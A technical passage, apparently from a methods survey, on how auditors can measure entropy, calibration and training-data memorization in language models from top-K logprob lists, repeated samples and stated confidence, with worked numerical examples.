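The entropy is lowest when the hidden mass is concentrated in as few tokens as the cap allows, and highest when it is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. In the example, the entropy must lie between 2.35 and 4.59 bits. Both shortcuts give values outside this range, so the auditor could reject them without knowing anything more about the model.

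Moslonka and colleagues give a tighter upper limit that relies on their decoding settings. They sample from the top 50 tokens, so they assume that all the hidden mass belongs to tokens in that group. In this example, that leaves 45 hidden tokens and gives a maximum of 2.83 bits, which is below the true 3.50. The limit fails because raw logprobs describe the distribution before the cut to 50 tokens, so t includes mass on tokens that sampling would later remove. The limit is guaranteed to hold only if the logprobs come from after the cut.

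An error that varies between positions can also reverse a comparison. A position with four equally likely tokens and no others has an entropy of 2 bits, and a top-5 list includes all four. The renormalized lists would give that position 2.00 bits and the example 1.64, even though the example is much more uncertain. Meng and colleagues rank hints for math problems by how much each reduces entropy. They acknowledge that their limit on the error is larger than the typical difference between hints, so it can't guarantee the ranking. They compared the ranking with the hints' measured effect on accuracy and found a rank correlation of 0.68. For the related task of predicting which answers are correct, *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) found that top-20 lists worked about as well as the full vocabulary.

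An auditor can estimate the full entropy despite the missing tail if the API returns the sampled token's raw logprob even when that token is off the list. Drawing many tokens at temperature 1 with no truncation and averaging their surprise gives an unbiased estimate. A better method calculates the listed tokens' contribution exactly and uses draws only for the tail. In the example, about one draw in seven lands on a hidden token, which has a surprise of 12.70 bits. Multiplying that by the tail's probability of 0.15 and adding the listed tokens' 1.59 bits gives 3.50 bits. Real tails are uneven, so the auditor would need many such draws.

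### Filling in the missing tokens

Many calculations require a value for every token, so researchers often use a rule to assign values to the tokens missing from the list. The choice of rule can change the result by more than the difference they are trying to measure. Each rule below starts from the same five probabilities.

| Treatment of the hidden 0.15 | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 1.59 |
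| Set it to zero and renormalize | 1.64 |
| Put it all on one "other" token | 2.00 |
| Let it decay by a constant factor per rank | 2.59 |
| True distribution | 3.50 |
| Limits set by the list | 2.35 to 4.59 |

Giving unlisted tokens a probability of zero is the most damaging choice. It makes any text that contains one impossible, although the model could produce it. It can also make Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence infinite. This common measure of the difference between two distributions averages the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is infinite when the second distribution has a zero where the first has a positive value. Price and colleagues point out that this can happen merely because one system keeps 20 tokens and the other 30. Total variation stays finite because it adds up differences between probabilities.

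Zero-filling also distorts the probabilities of texts made entirely of listed tokens. With t = 0.15, renormalization raises every listed probability by 18%. If t were 0.15 at every position of a fifty-token text, the text's probability would be about 3,400 times too high.

In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate a larger one, using either its full distribution or top-K lists. They then measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The error was 0.7% with the full distribution. With top-K lists and no adjustment for the unlisted probability, it was 2.2% at 50 tokens, 4.7% at 12 and 10.6% at three. The small models had learned to put too much probability on the listed tokens.

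They then tried two fixes with 50-token lists. Spreading the remaining probability evenly over the vocabulary reduced the calibration error to 0.4%, but the model predicted text worse than one trained on the bare lists. Combining the hidden tokens into a single "ghost token" also reduced the error to 0.4%, and predictions improved. The ghost token keeps the hidden tokens' total probability, which is all that is known about them, without assuming how it is divided among them.

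A combined token works less well for entropy. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) adds an "other" token to make the probabilities sum to one, and notes that the resulting entropy is probably a slight underestimate. In the example, this method gives 2.00 bits, which is 1.50 bits too low. That is even below the lowest possible value, because a real token with the "other" token's probability of 0.15 would have ranked third and appeared on the list.

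*Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) estimates the tail by assuming a shape for it. The simplest version assumes that each hidden token is a fixed fraction as likely as the one ranked above it, and sets the fraction so that all the probabilities add up to one. In the example, the fraction is about five-sixths and the estimated entropy is 2.59 bits, which is consistent with the top-K list but still too low. The method was designed to detect machine-written text and did so well, with an average score of about 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That supports using an estimated tail to separate two groups of texts, but it doesn't show that the estimate is reliable at any one position.

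Other researchers give every missing token the same small probability, called a floor. When the API returns only the predicted token's probability, *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (2024) uses a floor to test whether a model was trained on a set of texts. Its rationale is that if the model predicts a different token, the missing one must be unlikely. But in the example, the second token has a probability of 0.20, and this rule would treat it the same as one with a probability of 0.00015. The choice of floor is also arbitrary. If three tokens in a passage are missing, lowering the floor from one in 100,000 to one in 10 billion makes the passage's calculated probability 10¹⁵ times smaller, even though the model hasn't changed.

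Surveys and multiple-choice tests need probabilities for only a few answer letters, but a top-K list may omit some of them. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compares models' answers with those of Americans in opinion polls, gives a missing option the highest probability the list allows, the cap c. Suppose the first three listed tokens in the example are A, B and C, and D is missing. D then receives 0.03, which becomes 3.7% after rescaling the four options to add up to one, though its real share could be close to zero. The cap is reasonable as an upper limit, but as an estimate it always favors the missing option.

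*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses a similar rule, but when several options are missing, it divides the leftover probability mass equally among them. The paper acknowledges that this equal share is not a bound on any option's true probability. When no option has a usable probability, it gives them all the same value. A failed measurement then looks like a balanced opinion, so an auditor should record such cases as missing.

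Rescaling to the answer options can also overstate entropy, because the options may not be the most likely tokens. If a model gives 0.90 to "I" and 0.05 each to A and B, the rescaled options have an entropy of 1 bit, while the full distribution has 0.57 bits.

A missing option often has so little probability that the rule for handling it hardly matters. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) requested 200 tokens per position, and at least one answer letter was still missing in 21.4% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Counting missing letters would have greatly overstated the problem, because the lists captured more than 96% of the relevant probability on every dataset.

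### How much probability the lists hide

Published measurements of t differ widely. Shapiro and colleagues report that, across 12 models, the most likely token holds 57–65% of the probability, the top five hold 88–98%, and the top 20 hold 95–99.7%. Nie and colleagues report an average t of 0.176 at K = 20, so their lists held only 82.4% on average. *CreditFilter* (2026), a study of training on math problems, measured how much probability four candidate tokens captured at each position.

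| Source and material | K | Hidden tail mass |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, small math model | 20 | 0.176 on average |
| Shapiro and colleagues, 12 models | 20 | 0.003 to 0.05 |
| Meng and colleagues, competition math | 20 | Up to about 0.05 |
| Moslonka and colleagues, short answers to questions | 10 | Median below 0.0001 |
| *CreditFilter*, correct solutions | 4 | 0.098 on average |
| *CreditFilter*, wrong solutions | 4 | 0.205 on average |

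Much of the gap probably arises because Nie and colleagues measured positions in prompts, while Shapiro and colleagues mainly study responses. In a prompt, hundreds of words could follow "A shop sells 12". In a worked solution, the next token is often a digit or symbol that the previous line has already determined.

Even within one response, t varies. In *CreditFilter*, the four tokens held only 69% of the probability at the most uncertain positions in correct solutions, and 48% in wrong ones. Outside roughly the most uncertain third of positions, they held at least 96%. A high average can therefore hide poor coverage at the few positions where the next token determines the approach, and auditors often care most about those positions.

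It also matters whether a study reports the mean or the median probability outside the list. Moslonka and colleagues found a median below 0.0001 across 180,000 tokens generated by a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, but a median describes a typical position and is unaffected by a minority with long tails. A mean of 0.176 could arise if a quarter of positions had about two-thirds of their probability outside the list and the rest had 1%, in which case the median would be only 0.01.

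Differences between models may also contribute to the gap. Nie and colleagues used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and larger models often make more concentrated predictions. But Shapiro and colleagues worked with models as small as 360 million parameters, so size alone is unlikely to explain the gap if those were among the 12. Fine-tuning could matter too. None of these studies varied the model, text and position separately.

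Temperature can greatly change t if the API returns processed logprobs. At T = 0.5, the hidden mass in the example falls from 0.15 to less than 0.0001. An auditor who saw only the processed list might conclude that the model had almost no tail.

A top-K list that covers 95% of the probability can still give an inaccurate entropy. If the example's listed tokens held 95% of the probability in the same proportions, and 1,000 hidden tokens shared the rest, the renormalized list would understate the entropy by 0.70 bits. At 99.7% coverage, the error would be about 0.05 bits. Shapiro and colleagues treat top-20 entropy as a close substitute for the full value, which is justified at the upper end of their coverage range but doubtful at the lower end.

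### What to report

In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) give a useful example of how to report top-K data. They used top-5 lists to study how models choose numbers in economic games. For each combination of model and prompt, they report the total probability of the valid answers in the list. They flag any combination where this total is below 90% and exclude it from analyses that need the full distribution. They never fill in missing values.

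However, excluding cases with low coverage can bias the remaining sample. A model that always picks the same number passes easily, but one that divides its probability equally among all 31 allowed numbers would have only 16% coverage if each number were one token, so the analysis would drop it. An auditor should therefore report how many cases were excluded and from which models, and check whether the conclusion holds when the excluded cases take their most extreme possible values.

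For every finding based on top-K lists, the auditor should report K, the temperature and whether the logprobs are raw or processed. The distribution of t is more informative than a single average, especially at the positions that decide the result. The auditor should also give lower and upper limits for any quantity that depends on hidden tokens and, if they add a single estimate, state the exact rule they used for missing tokens.

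For the example, the auditor would report a top-token probability of 0.50, a hidden tail mass of 0.15, a probability of at most 0.03 for any unlisted token, and an entropy between 2.35 and 4.59 bits. The list is enough to show that the entropy is above 2 bits, but to determine whether it is above 3 bits, the auditor needs a longer list, samples from the tail or the full distribution.

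## Measuring calibration with partial or no probabilities

A top-K list gives exact probabilities for the most likely tokens, which usually matter most for calibration. If a model is 80% confident in a one-token answer, that answer will be on the list. Without a list, an auditor can ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model how sure it is. But these methods measure different things, and a model can look well calibrated by one and badly overconfident by another.

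### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It is 60% confident in the other 40, and 26 of those (65%) are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

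Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between each confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both measures. The Brier score in the example is 0.194. If the model had given every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, 0.74, the ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to trust. Confidences of 0.80 and 0.65 would also give an ECE of zero, while still distinguishing the two groups. The Brier score is better in this second case, at 0.187 compared with 0.192.

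ECE comes out too high when there are few questions, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy count as error in either direction. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured ECE on random subsets of a gender-bias test. The average ECE fell from 0.263 with 50 questions to 0.240 with 500, and the standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The standard deviation for 500 questions is probably too small, since subsets of that size drawn from a pool of 771 overlap heavily.

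Some auditors only need to know which answers are most likely to be wrong. They use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

All of these measures need a confidence for each answer, and it can come from three places.

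| Source of confidence | What it measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer token | How likely the model is to write this answer next, given all the text so far | A top-K list that includes the answer, or scoring access |
| Agreement between repeated samples | How often the endpoint reaches this answer across runs | Sampled text, many times per question |
| Stated confidence | The number the model writes when asked how sure it is | Sampled text, once per question |

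### The probability of the answer token

Calibration is easiest to measure on multiple-choice tests, because the whole answer is a single letter. In 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* showed that the pre-trained model's probabilities for these letters were close to calibrated, and that the later training to make it an assistant reduced their calibration.

Even when the answer is a single letter, the auditor has to decide which probabilities to count. Most tokenizers use different tokens for a letter with a space before it and the same letter without one. Suppose a model has the following next-token distribution where its answer should begin.

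| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "B" | 0.54 |
| "B" after a space | 0.18 |
| "A" | 0.10 |
| "The" | 0.10 |
| "C" | 0.05 |
| "A" after a space | 0.02 |
| "D" | 0.01 |

The model's confidence in B could be anything from 0.54 to 0.96, depending on how the auditor reads this distribution.

| Method | Confidence in B |
|---|---|
| Most likely spelling only | 0.54 |
| Both spellings | 0.72 |
| Both spellings, renormalized over the options | 0.80 |
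| The same, from a top-5 list | 0.83 |
| Both spellings, renormalized over the options, from processed logprobs at T = 0.5 | 0.96 |

If the model gets 80% of such questions right, the first method makes it look underconfident by 26 points and the last makes it look overconfident by 16. The same choices affect survey answers that researchers read from first tokens.

Renormalizing over the answer options discards the probability of first tokens such as "The", which might begin "The answer is B" or "The question is unclear". This assumes that replies starting with "The" choose B as often as replies starting with an option letter do. An auditor can check this assumption by sampling a few replies that start with "The".

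The missing options matter much less, because the tokens outside the top-5 list have a total probability of only 0.03. The list omits "D" and one spelling of "A", but however that 0.03 is divided among the hidden tokens, the renormalized confidence in B must be between 0.80 and 0.83.

Temperature has a larger effect, raising the renormalized confidence from 0.80 to 0.96, but only if the server returns processed logprobs. Moslonka and colleagues report that OpenAI's API, like vLLM, typically computes logprobs from the raw logits, regardless of the sampling temperature.

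### Why rankings survive truncation

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested whether short lists of token probabilities make it harder to find a model's mistakes. Three open models solved two sets of math problems and then judged their own solutions with YES or NO. The confidence score was the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. Limiting the lists to the top 20 or top 40 tokens changed the AUROC by at most 0.000092 across the six combinations of model and problem set. When neither word appeared on the list, which happened for at most 7 of 4,883 solutions, they set the score to 0.5.

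The choice of spellings made little difference either. In the vocabulary of Gemma 3, one of the three models, a simple prefix rule for "no" matches 765 tokens, including "not" and "November". But switching to exact matches changed the AUROC by no more than 0.0011 for any model.

Losing the probabilities altogether was much worse. With only the sampled YES or NO, the AUROC for Qwen2.5 on the easier problem set fell from 0.873 to 0.582. Repeated sampling would be an inefficient replacement, because between 68% and 96% of the scores were within 0.02 of zero or one. A model with a 0.98 probability of YES returns NO about once in 50 draws, and one with a probability of 0.999 about once in 1,000, so an auditor would need hundreds of draws to tell them apart.

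AUROC can stay the same under truncation because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a calibrated model answers yes/no questions with confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, equally often. In processed logprobs at T = 0.5, these become 0.69, 0.84, 0.94 and 0.99. The order is the same, so the AUROC doesn't change, but the ECE rises from zero to 0.12. Gulati and Wunder report no calibration measure, so their result doesn't show that truncation leaves calibration unchanged.

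The order can change when a distortion affects some questions more than others. With many options, for instance, one question might have two answers at 0.50 each, while another has one answer at 0.45 and eleven at 0.05 each. At T = 0.5, the top probability for the first question stays at 0.50, but the top probability for the second rises to 0.88 and becomes the higher of the two.

Entropy is more susceptible to this problem because it depends on the whole tail and the missing amount varies between positions. Yet *Entropy Sentinel* found that using the full vocabulary instead of top-20 lists typically changed the AUROC of its entropy measures by only about 0.002. Where the difference was largest, about 0.03, the top-20 lists scored higher. This test used one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, on three sets of math and physics problems.

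Much shorter lists do make error detection worse. Shapiro and colleagues trained an error detector on lists of different lengths and measured its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and missed errors. The F1 was 0.593 with one token per position, 0.658 with ten and 0.670 with 20.

An auditor with an answer key can convert a distorted score into a usable probability. If answers with a score of 0.94 are right 80% of the time, the auditor can read 0.94 as 0.80. The corrected score helps predict errors, but it doesn't measure the model's own calibration. The correction also stops working if the provider changes the decoding settings, which is why *Entropy Sentinel* recommends retraining its predictor after such a change.

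### Confidence after the model has reasoned

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its answer token depends on the reasoning it has written. The earlier example model's reasoning favors answer A in 70% of runs and B in 30%, but the probability of its answer token is about 99% in nearly every run, whichever answer it gives. If A is right, the model is correct in 70% of runs, so an auditor who used that probability as the model's confidence would find it overconfident by about 29 points.

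The 99% accurately measures how likely the model is to write this answer after this particular reasoning. To estimate how likely it is to reach A from the prompt alone, the auditor has to repeat the whole run, including the reasoning.

The auditor could average A's token probability over those runs instead of counting answers, but this would reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 5% in this example, because almost all of the variation comes from the reasoning. An auditor who can run the model repeatedly therefore loses little when a provider withholds logprobs after reasoning.

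Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured this effect in open models that answer questions about images. They scored each kind of confidence by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is perfect. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on visual math problems.

| How the model answered | Accuracy | Ranking by token probability | Ranking by agreement |
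|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 64% | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| After a prompt to reason | 70–74% | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Version trained to reason | 80–81% | 0.01 | 0.77 |

As the model reasoned more, it became more accurate, but its token probabilities stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among ten samples became more informative. But when the task was to identify pet breeds, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, prompting the model to reason lowered the score for ranking answers by agreement from 0.53 to 0.26.

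To test the cause, the researchers took about 3,900 answers to another set of questions, masked every mention of the final answer in the reasoning, and recalculated the probability of the same answers. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for answers without reasoning, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Much of the inflated confidence therefore arose because the model had already written its answer in the reasoning. An outside auditor can't repeat this experiment on most commercial models, because the experiment requires both the full reasoning and scoring access.

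### Agreement between repeated samples

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration on open-ended questions by how often a model's sampled responses agreed. They drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence and counted the model as right if that group's answer was correct.

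Across more than 650 experiments, base models (those with no training beyond predicting text) were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Models trained further as assistants were often overconfident. The researchers compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that training on example conversations did little harm to calibration, while later training on preferences between responses caused significant miscalibration.

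Reasoning also disrupted calibration on math problems, sometimes by making the model underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was nearly always right, even when it led the others only modestly. If 60% of runs agree and the majority answer is right almost every time, the model is underconfident by this measure. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a model can be calibrated in this way only if it can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing, which it usually can't do on a hard math problem.

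Many studies use fewer than fifty samples per question. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) and Welch and colleagues both used ten, few enough to make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident.

Suppose a model has one favored answer to each question and spreads its other responses among many alternatives. It gives the favored answer with probability 0.6 on half the questions and 0.9 on the other half. The model is perfectly calibrated, so the favored answer is right 60% of the time on the first half and 90% on the second.

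An auditor draws ten answers to each question. All ten match with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 on the questions in the second half and 0.6¹⁰ = 0.006 on those in the first. Among the questions with ten matching answers, the true probability of success is therefore

(0.349 × 0.9 + 0.006 × 0.6) / (0.349 + 0.006) = 0.895

The auditor estimates the model's confidence on these questions at 100%, so the model looks overconfident by more than ten points. At the low end of the scale, it looks underconfident.

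| Matching answers | Estimated confidence | True probability of success | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.895 | 18% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.872 | 21% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.785 | 16% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.663 | 14% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.613 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.602 | 10% |
| 4 or fewer | 0.4 or less | 0.600 | 8% |

The ECE comes to 0.064, although the true value is zero. Adding more questions wouldn't reduce this error, because it comes from having only ten samples per question.

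Weather forecasters have the same problem when they estimate the chance of rain from a limited number of simulations. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, created perfectly reliable artificial forecasts and plotted how often events happened against their forecast probability. Their plots were close to the ideal line, which has a slope of 1, when each forecast used 250 simulations, but much flatter when each used 11.

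The expected slope for a perfectly calibrated model follows from a standard result about noisy measurements:

slope = V / (V + S/m)

Here V is the variance of the model's true confidence c across questions, S is the average of c(1 − c), and m is the number of samples per question. In the example, V is 0.0225 and S is 0.165, so the slope is 0.58 with 10 samples, 0.87 with 50 and 0.93 with 100.

The auditor can estimate this slope without an answer key. If s is the share of matching answers on a question, the average of s(1 − s)/(m − 1) over all questions estimates S/m. Subtracting that estimate from the variance of s gives V. Spaeth and Roberts advise judging forecasts against a slope adjusted this way rather than against 1.

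The auditor can also correct each estimate by moving it toward the average of 0.75. When all ten answers match, the corrected confidence is 0.75 + 0.58 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.895, which matches the true value. When four match, it is 0.55, which is much closer to the true 0.60 than the uncorrected 0.40.

Choosing the most common answer and measuring its share in the same samples adds another upward bias. If a model is split evenly between two answers, the more common answer in a set of ten samples makes up 62% of the set on average. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) avoids this by fixing one response as the answer and measuring how many of the others agree with it.

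An auditor needs about 370 samples to estimate a confidence near 0.6 on one question to within five percentage points, with 95% certainty. For a whole test, the auditor has to divide the sampling budget between the number of questions and the number of samples per question. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) derives an error bound with separate terms for these two numbers, so increasing one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

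In the ten-sample example, 10,000 requests would cover 1,000 questions with ten samples each or 200 questions with 50 each. Taking 50 samples would raise the slope from 0.58 to 0.87, but the standard error of the overall accuracy would grow from 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points. An auditor who doesn't plan to correct for the slope should probably take 50 samples per question.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that if a model is usually wrong, extra samples make its wrong answer look more certain. Agreement among samples also depends on the provider's decoding settings. A low temperature or a top-k cut makes answers agree more often, so the measured agreement describes the endpoint and may overstate the confidence of the underlying model.

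### Confidence stated in words

Asking a model how sure it is takes only one response and works on any endpoint that returns text. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that chat models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. This was useful for auditors because training models as assistants had made those probabilities less well calibrated.

A model's stated confidence is itself generated text. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) asked models to answer directly, after two or three sentences of reasoning, or after fully working through the problem, and then to rate their confidence from 0 to 1. The paper argues that longer reasoning can inflate this rating because it may reflect training patterns or the fluency of the reasoning more than the chance that the answer is right. It recommends comparing the rating with other signals,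 such as token probabilities where the provider returns them.

The timing of the request also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a confidence stated before reasoning should predict whether the model will solve the problem, while one stated after answering should predict whether that answer is right. If a model solves a problem in 70% of runs, the ideal confidence before reasoning is 0.7. After answering, the ideal would be close to 1 for a correct answer and close to 0 for a wrong one.

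An auditor who scores the first kind of confidence against a single answer will penalize the model for randomness it can't foresee. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, give the exact size of this penalty. If μ is the true chance of success on a question, then

Brier against μ = expected Brier against one answer − average of μ(1 − μ)

If a model states 0.7 on questions it solves 70% of the time, its expected score against single answers is 0.21. The average of μ(1 − μ) is also 0.21, so its score against μ is zero. The auditor must estimate μ from repeated samples, and with ten samples the noise adds 0.021 to the score. Subtracting the same s(1 − s)/(m − 1) term as before, with s now the share of correct answers, removes this bias. *Position* (2026) recommends the same kind of test, in which the model forecasts its performance on a question and the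 auditor compares that forecast with the model's accuracy over many attempts.

If the endpoint returns a top-K list, the auditor can learn more about the model's stated confidence than the written number shows. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) renormalizes the probabilities of the ten digits at the position just after "0." It then averages the midpoints of the digits' ranges, weighted by these probabilities, with 8 counting as 0.85 and 9 as 0.95. A model split evenly between 8 and 9 would have a confidence of 0.90, but its text would show only one of the two digits. A top-20 list has room for all ten digits, though it may omit unlikely ones.

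Developers can also train models to state their confidence more accurately. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), such training left a model's reasoning accuracy intact and led it to state low confidence in most of its wrong answers. Well-calibrated stated confidence doesn't show that the token probabilities are also calibrated, so auditors should always report which of the two they measured.

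### Calibration of long text

Researchers also apply the term "calibration" to long passages that have no right answer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) calls a model entropy calibrated if its average surprise at the text it generates equals its average surprise at text written by people. If a model's surprise averages 3 bits per token on its own stories and 2.5 bits on human ones, its entropy is too high, and its writing tends to become incoherent. If the entropy is too low, the writing becomes repetitive.

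Cao and colleagues tested base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on encyclopedia articles, stories and computer code. The models' entropy rose as they generated longer texts, while their surprisal on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. On articles and stories, larger models were hardly better calibrated than smaller ones. Yet Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated on questions they answered directly, so calibration on short answers is weak evidence of calibration over a thousand tokens.

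Truncated sampling and assistant training both lower the entropy of a model's output but raise the surprisal of human text. An auditor needs scoring access to measure this surprisal, since people often choose words that a top-20 list would omit. Top-k or top-p sampling gives some of those words a probability of zero, and a single such word makes the text's surprisal infinite under the truncated distribution. The auditor therefore has to use raw logprobs for the human text.

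## Measuring memorization from probabilities and from generated text

An auditor measuring memorization also needs probabilities for text that people wrote. To test whether a model has stored a passage from a novel, for example, the auditor needs the probabilities of the novelist's exact words. An auditor who relies on generated text instead may see the same model reproduce the passage every time, occasionally or never, depending on the decoding settings.

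### Memorization, extraction and membership

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization from extraction. A model has memorized a passage if its weights store the passage in some form, and extraction happens when the model reproduces that passage in its output. A model can memorize text that no known prompt extracts, so a failed extraction doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized the text.

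A text is a member if the training data included it or a near-copy. Membership inference is the attempt to determine this from the model's behavior. A model can't memorize a text it wasn't trained on, so good evidence of memorization is also evidence of membership. But a text can be a member without being memorized, because models forget or barely learn much of their training data.

Another difference, Liu and colleagues explain, is that extraction depends on how high a passage's probability is, while membership inference depends on how much training raised it. Suppose training raises a passage's probability from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹². This hundred-million-fold increase is a strong sign of membership, but the passage is still too unlikely to appear in practice. The closing line of a form letter, however, might have a probability of 0.5 whether or not the model was trained on that letter, so the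 model generates the line often, but this is not evidence of membership.

Liu and colleagues prove that a low risk of membership inference doesn't guarantee a low risk of extraction, or the reverse. In a version of GPT-2 trained further on emails from the energy company Enron, form emails and boilerplate notices were among the easiest texts to extract. Success at membership inference depended mainly on how much training had raised an email's probability. An audit that relies on membership inference can therefore miss the passages a model is most likely to reproduce.

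### One attempt or many

The usual test is called discoverable extraction. The auditor takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and records a yes or no for whether greedy decoding produces the other 50 exactly. Most researchers accept 50 tokens, about 37 words, as long enough to rule out coincidence.

Hayes and colleagues replaced this answer with a probability. If q is the generation probability of the correct continuation, the chance of producing it at least once in n independent tries is

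P(at least one match) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

To reach a chance of P, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − q)

An auditor with scoring access can calculate q from one request, after adjusting for the decoding settings. To check the formula, Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages with Pythia 6.9B, and the observed frequencies matched the predictions. Greedy decoding missed the passage described earlier, but top-k sampling produced it 16.2% of the time, so 17 tries give a 95% chance of producing it at least once. Greedy tests missed more memorization in larger models and for passages that appeared more often in the training data.

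The settings matter a lot even for a passage the model knows well. Suppose a continuation has 50 tokens, and the model ranks each correct token first and gives it a probability of 0.95.

| Decoding | Chance of a match in one try | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the whole vocabulary at T = 1 | 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077 | 38 |
| Truncated sampling that keeps 0.98 of the probability at each step | (0.95/0.98)⁵⁰ = 0.21 | 13 |
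| Greedy decoding | 1 | 1 |
| Top-k sampling, if one correct token ranks below k | 0 | No number is enough |

In the second row, renormalization raises the probability of each correct token from 0.95 to 0.969, which nearly triples the chance of matching all 50. For the last row, suppose that one of the 50 tokens ranks 41st, with a probability of 0.001. Sampling from the whole vocabulary would produce the passage about once in 12,000 tries, but sampling with k = 40 and greedy decoding never would.

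Truncation therefore raises the measured extraction rate for passages whose tokens are all kept and lowers it to zero for passages that lose even one token. If a provider changes its truncation settings between two audits, the measured rate can rise or fall without any change in what the model has memorized.

Liu and colleagues found that truncation lowered the extraction rate when they tested Llama 3.1 8B on 900,000 overlapping 50-token stretches of web text. When they allowed few tries and required a 99% chance of success, sampling with k = 40 found fewer extractable passages than greedy decoding, because sampling sometimes picks lower-ranked tokens. The share of extractable passages grew with more tries but leveled off at about 1.5%, even with 100,000 tries per passage. The remaining passages included tokens ranked below 40th, which sampling with k = 40 never picks.

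Generation settings also matter for diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, in any order. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* that such a model is more likely to reproduce training text exactly when it fills in the blanks over more steps. With more steps, the model chooses each token after seeing more of the correct text around it.

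### A limit that holds for every temperature and top-k setting

An auditor who doesn't know which settings an attacker will use can calculate a worst case from the ranks of the correct tokens. If a token ranks r-th, at least r − 1 others are at least as likely, so its own probability can't exceed 1/r. Changing the temperature doesn't alter the ranking, and a top-k cut that keeps the token also keeps everything ranked above it. Liu and colleagues multiply these limits together:

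q ≤ 1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … × 1/r₅₀

Putting this value of q into the earlier formula gives the limit for n tries. If every token in a passage ranks first, the limit for one try is 1, which greedy decoding achieves. If one token ranks 41st and the rest rank first, the limit for one try is 1/41, so a 95% chance of success takes at least 122 tries. Ordinary sampling at temperature 1 would take about 37,000 tries.

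No real attacker is likely to get close to this limit. To reach 1/41, the attacker would have to decode greedily for 49 tokens and, at exactly the right position, switch to settings that make the top 41 tokens equally likely, which requires already knowing the passage. The limit also applies only to the prompt the auditor tested, and another prompt might work better. Liu and colleagues tried computer-optimized prompts on 200 email passages, but these barely outperformed the 50 tokens that originally came before each passage.

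The rank limit remains useful when an auditor has only a top-K list. If a correct token is missing from a top-20 list, its rank is at least 21, so it multiplies the limit by at most 1/21. With two missing tokens, q is at most 1/441, and an attacker would need at least about 1,300 tries. The auditor can't calculate q from such a list but can show that a passage is hard to extract.

Liu and colleagues used this method to test several defenses on a set of books. About 20% of the passages were extractable from Llama 3.1 8B within 2³² (about 4.3 billion) expected tries. The share fell to 0.4% for a version trained to follow instructions and then to avoid reciting its training data. Also limiting the API's output reduced the share to 0.03%.

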